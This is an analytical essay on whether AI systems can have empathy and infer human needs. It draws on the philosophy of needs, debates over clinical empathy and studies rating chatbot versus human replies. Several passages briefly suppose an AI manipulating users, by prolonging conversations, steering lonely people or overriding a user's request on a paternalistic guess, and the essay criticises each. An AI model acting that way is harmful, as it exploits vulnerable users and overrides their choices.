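# Whether AI systems could develop empathy for humans, and whether asking questions could let a system infer human needs

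## What empathy is, and how needs differ from wants

Most people use "empathy" to mean the ability to understand and share what another person feels. It is one of the main ways people find out what others need. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient who keeps asking for water is frightened. Many people now also bring their problems and tasks to AI systems that reply in fluent and often warm language. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could have empathy and whether it would need empathy to be useful.

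Part of the disagreement is over what "empathy" means. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (Howcroft, Benford and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling-into", which the philosopher Robert Vischer coined in 1873 to describe how a viewer engages with a painting or statue. It had entered English as "empathy" by 1909, still mostly in connection with art. In 1935 the psychoanalyst Theodor Reik complained that the concept "has come to mean so much that it is beginning to mean nothing". Social psychologists began using it in the late 1940s for the understanding of other people. Today, writers outside medicine usually take empathy to include sharing the other person's feeling. Within health care, they usually mean that a practitioner understands the patient's emotion and communicates that understanding, without sharing the emotion. A chatbot that accurately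 named a patient's fear and felt nothing would meet the clinical definition of empathy but not the common one.

### The components of empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into three parts, as Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024) do in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is sharing another person's feeling because that person has it, while knowing that it is theirs. Empathic concern, which many writers call compassion, is being moved to protect or improve another person's welfare.

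A person can have one of these with little or none of the others. Suppose a woman returns to her desk pale and silent after a phone call because her mother has gone into hospital. The colleague opposite sees at a glance how she feels, feels nothing in particular himself, and uses the moment to get her agreement to a holiday rota she would otherwise have disputed. He has cognitive empathy but neither affective empathy nor concern. The man at the next desk has no idea what has happened, but he feels her dread, knows that it is hers, and goes for a walk to get away from it. He has affective empathy with very little understanding and no concern. The receptionist thinks the woman is hung-over and feels cheerful herself, but covers the woman's afternoon calls because she wants her day to go better. She has concern without shared feeling or an accurate understanding.

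The components are not completely separate. The man who walks out has at least recognised whose dread it is, and nobody could be concerned for a person about whom they understood nothing. But the case shows why "does it have empathy?" is a poor question to ask of a machine until somebody says which component they mean, since cognitive empathy can help a swindler exploit people as much as it helps a nurse care for them.

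Affective empathy differs from emotional contagion, in which a feeling spreads between people without the awareness that it belongs to someone else. Rubin and colleagues call this awareness "self-other differentiation". For example, one baby's crying sets off the others in a nursery, and a person in a panicking crowd panics too without knowing why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* treats contagion as only one of the inputs to empathy. This seems right, because the babies who start crying have learnt nothing about the first baby.

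Without that awareness, a person who has caught someone else's panic will try to relieve their own. Even with it, sharing a feeling does not guarantee help, because the empathiser may focus on their own distress. *The Nature of Empathy* distinguishes this distress from concern for the other person, and the man who left the office felt the distress. Patients seem to draw a similar distinction. In one study that Howcroft and colleagues describe, patients used "compassion" for understanding that came with an intention to act, and "sympathy" for a kind of pity that they found shallow and unhelpful.

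### Two accounts of how people read minds

Philosophers have two main explanations of how people achieve cognitive empathy. According to one, simulation theory, people understand other minds roughly by putting themselves in the other person's position, letting their own mental processes run, and attributing the result to that person. For example, to judge whether a friend will find a puzzle hard, you could try it yourself and then adjust for the fact that she is better at puzzles than you are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* explains that, on this view, people don't need a body of facts about human psychology, because each person's own mind can stand in for the other's. Perspective taking, the deliberate version of this process, means imagining oneself in another person's position to judge what they think or feel.

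The rival account is that people use a theory. From early childhood they learn everyday generalisations, such as that people who want something and believe they can get it will usually try, and that people who have lost someone often withdraw. They then use these to infer what a particular person thinks or feels from what that person says and does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* traces an early form of the idea to Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), which suggested that even our grasp of mental life comes from a folk theory rather than from looking inward. Some philosophers, including Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, defend a mixture of simulation and theory.

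Simulation relies on the simulator's own mental processes, so it should work best between people who are alike. If it were the only way to understand another mind, a machine without anything like human emotions would be at a serious disadvantage, because it would have no suitable processes to run. But a system could in principle have an excellent theory of grief without ever having grieved. The mixed view is probably the safest one to hold about humans, but it leaves the question about machines open, because evidence that people simulate would not show that simulation is necessary for understanding minds.

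### Preferences, interests and needs

Understanding what someone feels isn't enough to know what they need. A retired widow might ask an AI assistant to arrange a weekly grocery delivery. The request is clear and easy to carry out, but she could have several reasons for making it. Walking may have begun to hurt. She may have been avoiding people since her husband died, including those she meets at the shop. Or she may be short of time, perhaps because she looks after her grandchildren most days.

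Each of these calls for different help. If walking hurts, the delivery is useful, but she should probably also see a doctor, and an assistant that only arranged the delivery would leave the pain untreated. If she is avoiding people, the delivery may harm her by removing the one errand that still brings her into contact with them, and a neighbour to shop with might help her more. If she is just busy, the delivery is all the help she wants or needs, and questions about her knees or her grief would be a nuisance.

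Throughout, the widow prefers delivery to going to the shop. A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, whether she states it or shows it in a choice. An interest is broader. Something is in a person's interest if it serves one of her goals or makes her life go better. A person needs something, in the sense used here, if lacking it harms her, whether or not she wants it or knows of it. A better brand of coffee may be in the widow's interest, but she does not need it.

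Harry Frankfurt did much to establish the link between need and harm. His "Necessity and Desire" (1984) asks why a need should carry more moral weight than a wish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his answer depends on how much control a person has. Some needs depend on a desire the person could give up. Someone who plans to bake a cake for a fair needs eggs, but can end that need by dropping the plan. Other needs depend on a desire the person cannot give up, such as an addiction. Still others involve no desire, as when a sick person needs medicine. Frankfurt held that going without harms a person only with the last two kinds of need, and that only these have special moral force. *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, by McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, makes control central in a similar way. A hunger striker, for example, can refuse food but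 cannot stop needing it.

In "Claims of Need" (1985), David Wiggins tried to define exactly how needs are linked to harm. He started from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that to say an organism needs an environment is to say "it won't flourish unless it has it", and Joel Feinberg's that a person needs a thing if he will come to harm without it (both quoted in McLeod's *Knowledge of Need*, 2011). Wiggins added that the connection must hold necessarily. In the version that Colton reconstructs in *To Have a Need* (2023), a person needs *x* if there is some later time such that she has *x* in every realistically possible future in which she is unharmed at that time, and there is at least one such future. Wiggins also graded needs by how bad the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent it, how far the need could change, and whether something else would do instead. The needs that matter most morally,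 which he called vital, are those where the harm is grave, the need is hard to alter, and almost nothing can substitute for the thing needed.

Colton finds the definition too strict. Suppose someone wakes at sunset in the desert in shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night ahead. Most people would agree that she needs a large fire, that she needs warm clothes, and that she needs a vehicle to get out. Yet she could survive with any one of these alone, so none of them is present in every future in which she is unharmed. By Wiggins's definition, she therefore needs none of them, only something that will warm her or take her to safety. The definition also has trouble with risk, since people need vaccinations even though many would escape the disease without them. Colton therefore replaces "in every unharmed future" with a comparison. Roughly, a person needs a thing if her life would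 go worse without it than with it, measured against some satisfactory standard. For risks, he compares how well her life could be expected to go.

The comparison fits the widow's case better. No single arrangement is strictly necessary for her to eat, since a son could shop for her or a neighbour could drive her, but she may still need one of these kinds of help. Philosophers distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the particular things that meet it. Here nutrition is the need, and the delivery van is one of several satisfiers. Companionship is also a need, and David Braybrooke, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises in the same entry, counted it as a basic one because without it people cannot carry out ordinary social roles such as parent or citizen. So a delivery could meet her need for nutrition while making her need for companionship harder to meet, and no one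 could tell this from the wording of her request.

Some philosophers doubt that needs deserve a category of their own. Brian Barry argued in 1965 that "she needs *x*" is always short for "she needs *x* in order to do *y*", so only the ends matter. Wiggins replied that in the important cases the word "needs" already implies the end, which is to avoid harm. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, thinks "need" works like "must". "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" both state what some standard requires, and only the standard differs. He concludes that need is not a fundamental moral idea. He may well be right, but defining needs in terms of harm is still useful here, because he also finds it plausible to understand what a person must have for her own good in that way.

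The worry about paternalism is harder to set aside, because if needs can differ from wants, somebody may claim to know a person's needs better than she does. James Griffin gives the case of a group of scholars who must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. They need the equipment and have only an informed desire for the library, but it would be odd to force the equipment on them if they value the library more. Defenders of needs reply that the people concerned can take part in deciding what they need and how to meet it. An assistant that guessed the widow was lonely and booked her into a coffee morning in place of the delivery would therefore have acted wrongly, even if the guess was right. But her word can't be final either, since people can be mistaken about their own needs.

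### The assistant, and the positions on whether it needs empathy

The kind of assistant she would use today runs on a language model, a program that produces text. Developers first have the program predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program to make what the author actually wrote slightly more probable. Patterns in how people feel and respond to their feelings help predict the text of a condolence letter or a quarrel in a novel, so a model can learn a good deal about these patterns. At this stage it only continues text and isn't reliably helpful. Developers then collect ratings of its answers, from people or from other models that stand in for them, and adjust it towards the answers that score higher, often by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Neither stage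 requires the program to feel anything, and a high rating shows that the rater approved of an answer, which may not be what the person asking needed.

The remaining questions are whether an artificial system can have empathy in any meaningful sense, and whether a system without it could still learn what people need by asking them, watching them and using their feedback.

Some hold that empathy requires feeling. Rubin and colleagues expect machines to recognise emotions well, but argue that present systems share neither joy nor sorrow and cannot genuinely care. On this view, a machine's message of sympathy to the widow would be untruthful, however well it read. Others define empathy by how it serves the recipient. If the widow feels understood and gets the right help, they think what went on inside the machine matters little. They focus on what Howcroft and colleagues call artificial empathy,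 the outward expression of empathy in a system's behaviour.

Those who believe that empathy can be engineered want to give the machine internal processes that play the role of shared feeling and concern in a person, so that the widow's distress would change how the system behaves as well as how it phrases its reply. The remaining position is that inference can replace empathy. McLeod does not write about AI, but he offers some philosophical support for this position. He argues that needs, like illnesses, have signs and symptoms, and that we learn about them through testimony and inference. A doctor can establish that a patient needs an operation without sharing the patient's pain, and on this view an assistant could find out in much the same way why the widow has stopped going to the shop.

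## The case that a machine cannot have empathy because it does not feel

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, think that people who are ill, grieving or afraid need a kind of empathy that no machine can supply, however far the technology advances. They accept that AI could still do a great deal for patients without feeling anything, since they expect it to be very useful in diagnosis and grant that it may become good at cognitive empathy.

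### An argument from the clinic

They define clinical empathy as "emotion-guided imagining" of what a moment in a patient's life feels like or means to that patient. The moment might be hearing that one has cancer. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinical empathy means imagining what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, with one's own emotions as a guide.
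2. Patients benefit from this empathy because they notice it while it is happening.
3. A clinician who resonates with a patient's changing emotions pays attention to what matters to that patient.
4. Applying rules to cases, or inferring feelings from outward signs, cannot do the work of this attention.
5. An AI system can only apply rules and draw inferences. It has no emotions and no motive to help.
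6. So an AI system cannot have clinical empathy.
7. A system that merely seemed to have it would mislead patients, or would lower what people expect of human carers.
8. So empathic AI is either impossible or unethical.

Studies of consultations suggest that patients benefit from a doctor's empathy. Patients tend to drop emotional hints before they reveal anything important. A woman may say anxiously that her headache "just kept coming back", and tell the rest only if the doctor seems to grasp that it matters to her. Patients also follow treatment better when they trust the doctor, and their trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when there is cause for worry. Patients fail to follow about half of all medical recommendations, so greater trust could make a large difference. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they discussed their diagnosis coped better afterwards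 and looked for treatment and support groups more actively.

These findings all concern what patients perceive. A doctor who felt nothing but seemed worried might get the same history and the same trust from patients. Montemayor and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that the better outcomes require the patient to feel empathised with, but leave open what the clinician must feel. To conclude that the clinician needs emotions, they must rely either on the claim about attention or on the claim that a convincing appearance would be dishonest.

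### Whether attention needs feeling to guide it

Montemayor and colleagues argue that a doctor's feelings help direct his attention. A consultation contains far more detail than anyone can follow up. Suppose the woman with the headaches mentions her job, her sleep, her new glasses and the fact that her brother used to get headaches too. A doctor who picks up her dread at that point will drop the questions about glasses and ask about the brother, and may learn that he died of a brain tumour. The doctor's own unease, rather than a rule, makes that remark stand out, and it helps him imagine what the past fortnight has been like for this patient. Montemayor and colleagues add that people can't simply decide to resonate with someone, but they can decide to listen closely, which often brings resonance, and the resonance then improves the listening.

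This account of how good doctors work is believable, but it doesn't show that feeling is the only way to notice what matters to a patient. A system might learn from thousands of transcripts that people often mention a relative's illness in passing when it is what frightens them most, and so ask about the brother. Feelings can also misdirect attention. People empathize more with those close to them and members of their own group, as Rubin and colleagues note, so a doctor who relies on resonance may miss the dread of a patient whose manner is unfamiliar.

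Montemayor and colleagues foresee a substitute of this sort and call it "empathy*". They object that such a system could help only by accident, because it has no intention to help that would lead it to work out what the patient needs from what the patient said. This is too strong. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it's no accident that it goes off in a fire, since somebody designed and tested it to do so. The objection has more force against a system whose makers had a different aim. If a company trained a system to keep patients talking, it might ask about the brother only because such questions prolong conversations, and it would stop helping whenever helping didn't keep the patient talking. That is a serious risk, but it depends on what people train the system to do.

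They also draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that people don't discover their own sadness by noticing that they are hanging their heads. They argue that people don't usually work out that a friend is sad by comparing her posture with their own when sad, either, and that empathy is more like something that happens to a person. They conclude that machines can't empathise, because a machine could only do this kind of matching. But a language model has no posture to match. It learns about sadness from what people have written, which is closer to learning a theory than to reasoning from one's own case. And even if Wittgenstein was right about people, a being that relied on inference wouldn't necessarily misunderstand them.

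### Whether feeling needs a body or consciousness

Montemayor and colleagues deny that the whole argument rests on consciousness. They argue that the person who empathises needs no particular qualia, the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. Attending to one's own qualia can even get in the way, they say, since the focus should be on the other person. They require only that both parties be emotional beings, and they allow that emotions might be a kind of judgement. They extend their conclusion to a future machine that is conscious but not organic, because they think it would still lack the motivation that comes with a social and emotional life.

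Elsewhere, the paper roots empathy in "biologic experiences" and objects that with a machine there is "no biological agent" at the other end. If the felt quality of emotion isn't necessary, biology must matter for some other reason, and the paper doesn't really give one. On a judgement theory, being afraid for someone is roughly judging that a person you care about is in danger. A machine might be incapable of this because it cares about nobody, but being made of silicon would not be enough to rule it out.

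Other writers give better reasons for treating feeling as central to empathy. *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* (Currie, 2026) collects several of them, though it is mainly about whether people can empathise with chatbots. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that emotion motivates people to help, and that without it they would be like Mr Spock in *Star Trek*, constantly puzzled about why others feel as they do. The philosopher Olivia Bailey describes a "humane understanding" in which the empathiser uses a feeling of their own to make sense of the other person's emotion. If Bailey is right, a machine without feelings would lack this kind of understanding even if it predicted everything that a grieving person would say and do.

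Currie herself says that GPT has no body in which love or sadness could take effect, and suspects that without emotional experience it can't fully grasp emotional concepts. She also mentions GPT's statement that it cannot act out of love or compassion. That statement is poor evidence either way, because developers train models in how to describe themselves. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, doubt that a "self-report" by an AI system even has a clear meaning.

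The claim that feeling requires a living body remains unproven, and Currie says that whether chatbots can empathise with people is an open empirical question. Some researchers want to build machines that, like living bodies, have a stake in their own survival. Others look inside current models for functional emotions, which are states that affect behaviour as an emotion would, without claiming that the models feel anything. Rubin and colleagues are more careful than Montemayor and colleagues, because they limit their claim to AI "at least in its current form".

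### What empathy tells the person who receives it

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues from the recipient's side in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She starts from what she calls the "artificial-empathy paradox", in which people like an AI system's empathic reply until they learn where it came from. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, set out her two explanations before criticising them. The first is that people who know a machine produced the words cannot sense that anyone is sharing their pain or joy. Perry says in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) that AI "doesn't feel anything with you". The second is that human empathy takes time and emotional effort. People have a limited supply of both and tend to save them for those who matter to them, so giving them to a friend shows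 the friend that she matters. A machine gives up neither and would respond as warmly to anybody.

Suppose a neighbour and an AI assistant each send the widow the same message on the anniversary of her husband's death. The neighbour's message shows her that somebody nearby thinks about her, because the neighbour had to remember the date and may have been tempted to avoid an awkward subject. The assistant's message doesn't show this, since all it needed was access to a calendar. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports a similar finding by Perry's group. In nine experiments with over 6,000 people, participants valued the same reply more when they thought a person had written it.

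In recent work, Perry recasts this as an argument about prediction. According to *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), genuine empathy changes what people expect of a relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person will stay. The widow can now expect her neighbour to come round if she falls ill. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Perry describes experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder had made. The effort participants perceived strongly predicted empathy, trust and support.

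Tagesson and Stenseke reply that attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which researchers told some participants that an AI system had caring motives, others that it had manipulative motives, and others that it had no motives. Those who heard that it cared found it more empathetic. But this shows only that people can come to believe that a machine cares, which Perry can accept. If that belief is false, the widow is wrong to take the message as a sign of care. Tagesson and Stenseke also point out that a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child recognises it, but the parent in that example does care.

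Their stronger argument is that today's general-purpose chatbots are the wrong test. They imagine an algorithm tuned to one person, which treats that person as more important than anyone else and shows more empathy as the relationship deepens. If such an assistant had helped the widow every day for five years, that would be good evidence that it would help her tomorrow, and probably better than one kind message from a neighbour. So if empathy matters only because it predicts future help, a good record could make up for a machine's lack of effort, and the "never" in Perry's title goes too far. But the widow may also want to matter to somebody who could have spent the afternoon with other people. Tuning an algorithm to one person does not answer that part of Perry's argument, because the company could run another copy of the assistant for the man next door and neither copy would give anything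 up.

### Stakes, vulnerability and answerability

Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's relationships with machines for decades, calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy" in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*. In 2024 she spoke at a college reunion where many of her classmates had lost partners or were ill. During the talk, she told ChatGPT on her phone that she was finding the occasion hard, and a male voice told her to take care of herself. She spent the rest of the talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone. In the following days, her classmates asked her to help them install ChatGPT.

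For Turkle, empathy means putting yourself in someone's place, caring that you are there, and committing to "stay the course". She argues that a chatbot has no stake in the conversation and no life that the user is part of. She makes the same case in her book *Artificial Intimacy* (September 2026). In the Harvard Gazette's *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (2026), she calls a chatbot's use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots", because there is no "I" to care what happens to the user.

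Turkle also argues that a chatbot has no standing to talk about loss because it has no body or human life cycle. This is less convincing if it means that the helper must have had the same experience. A 22-year-old nurse who has never lost anyone close to her may still greatly comfort the widow, and Currie accepts that people can empathise with a grief they have never felt. Turkle could answer that the nurse has at least loved people and knows that she could lose them. But then the difference between the nurse and the chatbot is that things can go well or badly for the nurse, and that she cares how they go for the widow.

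In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) makes a related argument about medicine. He thinks care involves responding to a patient's needs as they arise, treating the patient as a particular person, and being answerable to others for how one interpreted those needs. He borrows Harry Frankfurt's idea that caring about something means being unable to remain indifferent to it. He adds that carers are themselves vulnerable, since they can need care too, and that a machine has no place in such relationships.

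One of his examples is a patient who has gone home from hospital and gets automated messages asking about pain, fever and whether she is taking her tablets. The system may well catch a dangerous symptom. But if she replies that she is "managing" and doesn't mention that she hasn't got out of bed since Tuesday, the system may not notice the omission, and it can't take responsibility for missing it.

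The claim about vulnerability is the weaker part of the argument. Many religious people believe that a God who cannot be harmed cares for them. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to be contradicting themselves, so vulnerability is probably not part of what "care" means. The claim about answerability is harder to dismiss, and answerability has little to do with feeling. A doctor who feels nothing for her twentieth patient of the day is still answerable for how she treats him, and a machine would not become answerable by feeling deep sorrow for him.

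However, people can provide the answerability that AI lacks. Wagner accepts that AI may be valuable where it assists a clinician who remains responsible, and he mainly criticizes systems that replace the clinician's dealings with the patient. He cites an experiment that randomly assigned patients to imagine ordinary care, AI overseen by a doctor, or AI alone. Those who imagined AI alone reported less trust and satisfaction than the others. He also attributes several of the limits he describes to medical AI "as currently designed", so his case is mostly about how hospitals should use currently available systems.

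### Different uses, different kinds of empathy

Schaich Borg and Read think it is a mistake to look for the one true kind of empathy and then ask whether machines have it. They list seventeen capabilities that various definitions require, such as knowing what a person believes, having an emotional response, and acting on it. They then ask which of these a system would need for three medical uses. (A research grant from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supported part of Schaich Borg's work.)

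A system that answers medical questions online needs the least information about its users. It should answer gently, because a curt reply can leave people too frightened or ashamed to follow the advice or ask again. It may be enough for the system to judge whether someone is likely to be upset and to say that it is natural to be concerned. An assistant for elderly or disabled people needs much more information. If it is guiding a confused man home, for example, it should detect whether he has seen the traffic light and can hear its instructions. It can do this with cameras, sensors and statistical models. Neither system has to be conscious or share anyone's feelings, though both might benefit from imitating someone who does.

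The remaining use is as a care provider, such as a therapist, whose patients must feel truly cared for without being misled. Here Schaich Borg and Read agree that the system would need real feelings. It should feel bad when things go badly for the patient and good when they go well, and these feelings should reliably lead it to help. It would not have to feel exactly what the patient feels. They say nobody knows how to build such a system or whether anyone ever will.

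Schaich Borg and Read therefore concede the case that Montemayor and colleagues cared about most, though they deny that the argument covers the rest of medicine. But they reach this result partly by definition, since they describe the care provider's job as one that requires genuine care. They admit there is little evidence about which kinds of empathy patients want from AI systems. Some people might find sympathy from a machine annoying and prefer that it just anticipate what would help.

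They also argue that people may expect an unfeeling machine to be right more often than a friend. If a friend wrongly thinks that you are sad about a job you were glad to lose, you will probably still give her credit for trying to understand, but an unfeeling machine cannot earn that credit. Being right more often could be difficult, because faces and words don't always reveal what a person feels. Schaich Borg and Read note that many systems that read emotions from video cannot represent the thoughts that caused the emotion. Such a system might correctly label the widow as sad without identifying the cause.

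### If empathy means only understanding

The usual clinical definition of empathy doesn't require shared feeling. A reader who accepts only that definition should reject the claim that empathic AI is impossible, since even Montemayor and colleagues grant that AI may be quite good at cognitive empathy. The main objection to this conclusion is Bailey's argument, which applies only if a doctor must feel something to understand a patient.

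The worry about deception is narrower on the cognitive definition. A machine that feels nothing still misleads the widow if it says "I'm hurting with you," but not necessarily if it says "that sounds frightening." Montemayor and colleagues accept that people who know they are using a machine could benefit from something like a smart journal that helps them reflect on their emotions. They would rather call this "AI feedback on emotions" than empathy, because hospitals under financial pressure might use the word "empathy" to justify cutting the hours that staff spend with patients. This is sensible advice even on the cognitive definition, since most patients will take "empathy" to include feeling.

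They also worry that a machine with cognitive empathy but no emotional empathy would resemble a psychopath, who may read people very well and feel no remorse about manipulating them. The comparison is a little unfair, because a machine may not have a psychopath's selfish aims. But the worry becomes more serious because the machine's makers have aims of their own, and a system that recognises loneliness could help a company sell things to lonely people.

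The arguments about commitment and answerability don't depend on how empathy is defined. The assistant gives up nothing by sending its message to the widow, and somebody else has to answer for any harm the message does. How much this matters depends on what she is looking for. Rubin and colleagues suggest that people come to therapy wanting practical tools, human connection or both, and that they can be wrong about which they need more. They also report that people call crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to. An assistant with no feelings might correctly work out that the widow is lonely, and its best response might then be to suggest that she ring her neighbour.

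## The case that empathy should be judged by how it serves the person who receives it

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) sets aside the question of whether a machine can feel. The three psychologists and one philosopher who wrote it have disagreed in the past about whether empathy is a good thing, but they agree that expressions of empathy can leave a person feeling understood and cared for. They want researchers to study that effect from the recipient's side. If the widow writes to her assistant at two in the morning and goes back to bed feeling less alone, they would count that in the assistant's favour.

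### The faults of human empathy

Human empathy is unreliable. People tire of giving it, avoid giving it to strangers because it takes effort, and find it easier with members of their own ethnic or religious group. They will also break fair rules to benefit someone they feel for. Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts inspired by the psychology experiments behind these findings. ChatGPT expressed sympathy for strangers, its sympathy did not decline over time, and it treated different groups alike. It also declined to favour the people it had sympathised with, citing fairness.

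The claim about tiredness is easy to believe, because a program doesn't work long shifts or sleep badly. The claim about groups needs better evidence than four researchers' own conversations with one product. Language models learn from human writing, and plenty of it favours one group over another. A model could also express equal sympathy to everybody but understand some people much less well, for instance because few people from their background write about grief online.

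Inzlicht and colleagues add that people often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged. A man who tells his doctor that he drinks "socially" might tell a chatbot how much he actually drinks. This may be the most useful part of their case, since an assistant can't help with a problem it hasn't been told about.

They acknowledge the risks. They think it is dishonest to let people believe that a machine's sympathy comes from a person. Someone who gets used to endless sympathy may start to find her friends cold. A company could use a trusted chatbot to steer people against their own interests, and a chatbot that sympathises with everything might encourage a man who wants to exploit his partner.

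In several of these cases the recipient feels well served but isn't. So "how it serves the recipient" can mean either how she feels when she reads the reply or whether her life goes better because of it. The second is what matters to somebody with a need, but nearly all the experiments measure the first.

### How people rate the replies

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025), published in the *British Medical Bulletin*, reviewed fifteen studies that compared chatbots with doctors, nurses or other health workers answering real patients' questions. In thirteen studies, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic. In the other two, both about skin complaints, they rated the dermatologists more empathic.

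Thirteen studies, all of ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, had data the reviewers could pool. On average, the chatbot's empathy ratings were 0.87 standard deviations higher than the humans' (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). A standard deviation measures how widely ratings typically spread around their average. The reviewers equate this difference to about two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that the chatbot's reply would seem more empathic than the human's.

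The results behind the average vary widely. One of the largest gaps, 1.91 standard deviations, came from a study of a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers for free. Clinicians who didn't know the source judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. One of the smallest gaps, 0.15 standard deviations, came from a comparison with neurologists. That was the only study to use a validated questionnaire, meaning one already checked to confirm that it measures what it is meant to. Most of the others used a single question that the researchers had written themselves. The neurology study used only four patient emails, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the pooled figure depends a good deal on how researchers ask about empathy.

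Length also seems to matter. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than those of the surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from theirs. A sceptic could say that ChatGPT scored higher because it wrote more. Inzlicht and colleagues could answer that patients want a reply from someone with time for them, and that busy surgeons often don't have that time.

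In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) tested GPT-4 against stronger human writers. In four experiments, 556 participants read descriptions of happy or painful experiences and compared a reply from GPT-4 with one from a person. For the early experiments, the researchers asked ten people to write replies and kept only the five most compassionate writers. Raters who did not know the source still gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the people 3.50, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations.

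The researchers then compared GPT-4 with trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4 scored 0.83 points higher than the volunteers on the five-point scale when raters did not know the source, and 0.38 points higher when they did. This is impressive, but crisis volunteers do most of their work by telephone. In a written paragraph, they cannot use their skill at hearing a caller's voice shake or waiting until he is ready to speak.

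In the last experiment every reply carried its true label, and GPT-4's lead was larger for caring (1.02 standard deviations) than for understanding (0.51). Participants knew that one of the writers was a machine, so the larger lead for caring probably means they were scoring the words rather than judging who really cared. The questions about caring covered things like offering comfort and expressing concern, which a text can do whatever its author feels.

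### What the label changes

If it is dishonest to hide that a machine wrote a reply, as Inzlicht and colleagues believe, then the ratings that matter most come from people who know a machine wrote it. Several experiments have isolated the effect of this knowledge by giving people the same words with different labels.

In the experiments by Perry's group, a language model wrote every reply, but people valued the same reply more if they thought a person had written it. The researchers also had the model write replies that stressed different parts of empathy. According to Harvard's D3 institute, which summarised the work, labelling a reply as AI-written made almost no difference to its rating if it showed understanding, but lowered the rating if it claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. Some participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply at once,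 and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem reports that they would wait days or even weeks.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied the real author as well as the label. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The chatbot's replies made them feel more heard, and the "AI" label made them feel less heard. Ovsyannikova and colleagues point out that the two effects cancelled when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by the person and the chatbot.

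Labelling advice as AI-written matters less in some settings. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed people advice for a friend who was facing a break-up. People had written half of the advice and GPT-4 the other half, and the researchers labelled it "human" or "AI" at random. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the labels had no significant effect. But the researchers had to exclude almost a third of the people they recruited because they could not recall their instructions correctly afterwards. They repeated the experiment with 500 participants and put the label on every page. Advice labelled "AI" then scored 3.60 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.91 for advice labelled "human". It also scored lower on whether the author seemed to have felt something similar. The real author had a larger effect on quality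 ratings, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and the human advice 3.46.

Festor and colleagues suggest that people may be getting used to AI writing. They had also picked texts that sounded especially human, which may have weakened the effect of the label. Another possible reason is that their participants judged advice about somebody else's break-up, whereas those in Yin's study had described their own difficulties. A person who is upset may care more about who is listening. But that can't be the full explanation, because Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people confided in a partner for 25 minutes and benefited whether they believed the partner was a person or a chatbot.

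The label effects suggest that a machine's inner life still matters when empathy is judged by its recipients, because recipients seem to care about it. If the widow is less comforted by "I'm so sorry" once she knows that nobody was sorry, the missing feeling has made the message worse for her by the standard that Inzlicht and colleagues propose.

### Rating AI higher and choosing people

In ordinary life, people usually choose whom to confide in and know whether it is a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reproduced these conditions in four studies with 691 participants. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as visiting their father to finally tell him how much they care and finding that he has died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN"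 or one marked "AI", read a reply that actually came from that source, and rated it. In the studies that used the team's own material, the AI replies came from ChatGPT-4o.

Participants chose the human deck between 57% and 62% of the time, yet rated the AI replies higher. The gap in ratings was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale in the first study, where undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. It shrank to about 0.2 points when the researchers used human replies that earlier raters had picked as good or that crisis responders had written.

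In the last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and said whether they would like a reply from a person or from AI. They knew they would later receive real replies to some of the situations. They chose a person 58% of the time, but they again found the AI replies slightly more empathetic. Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox".

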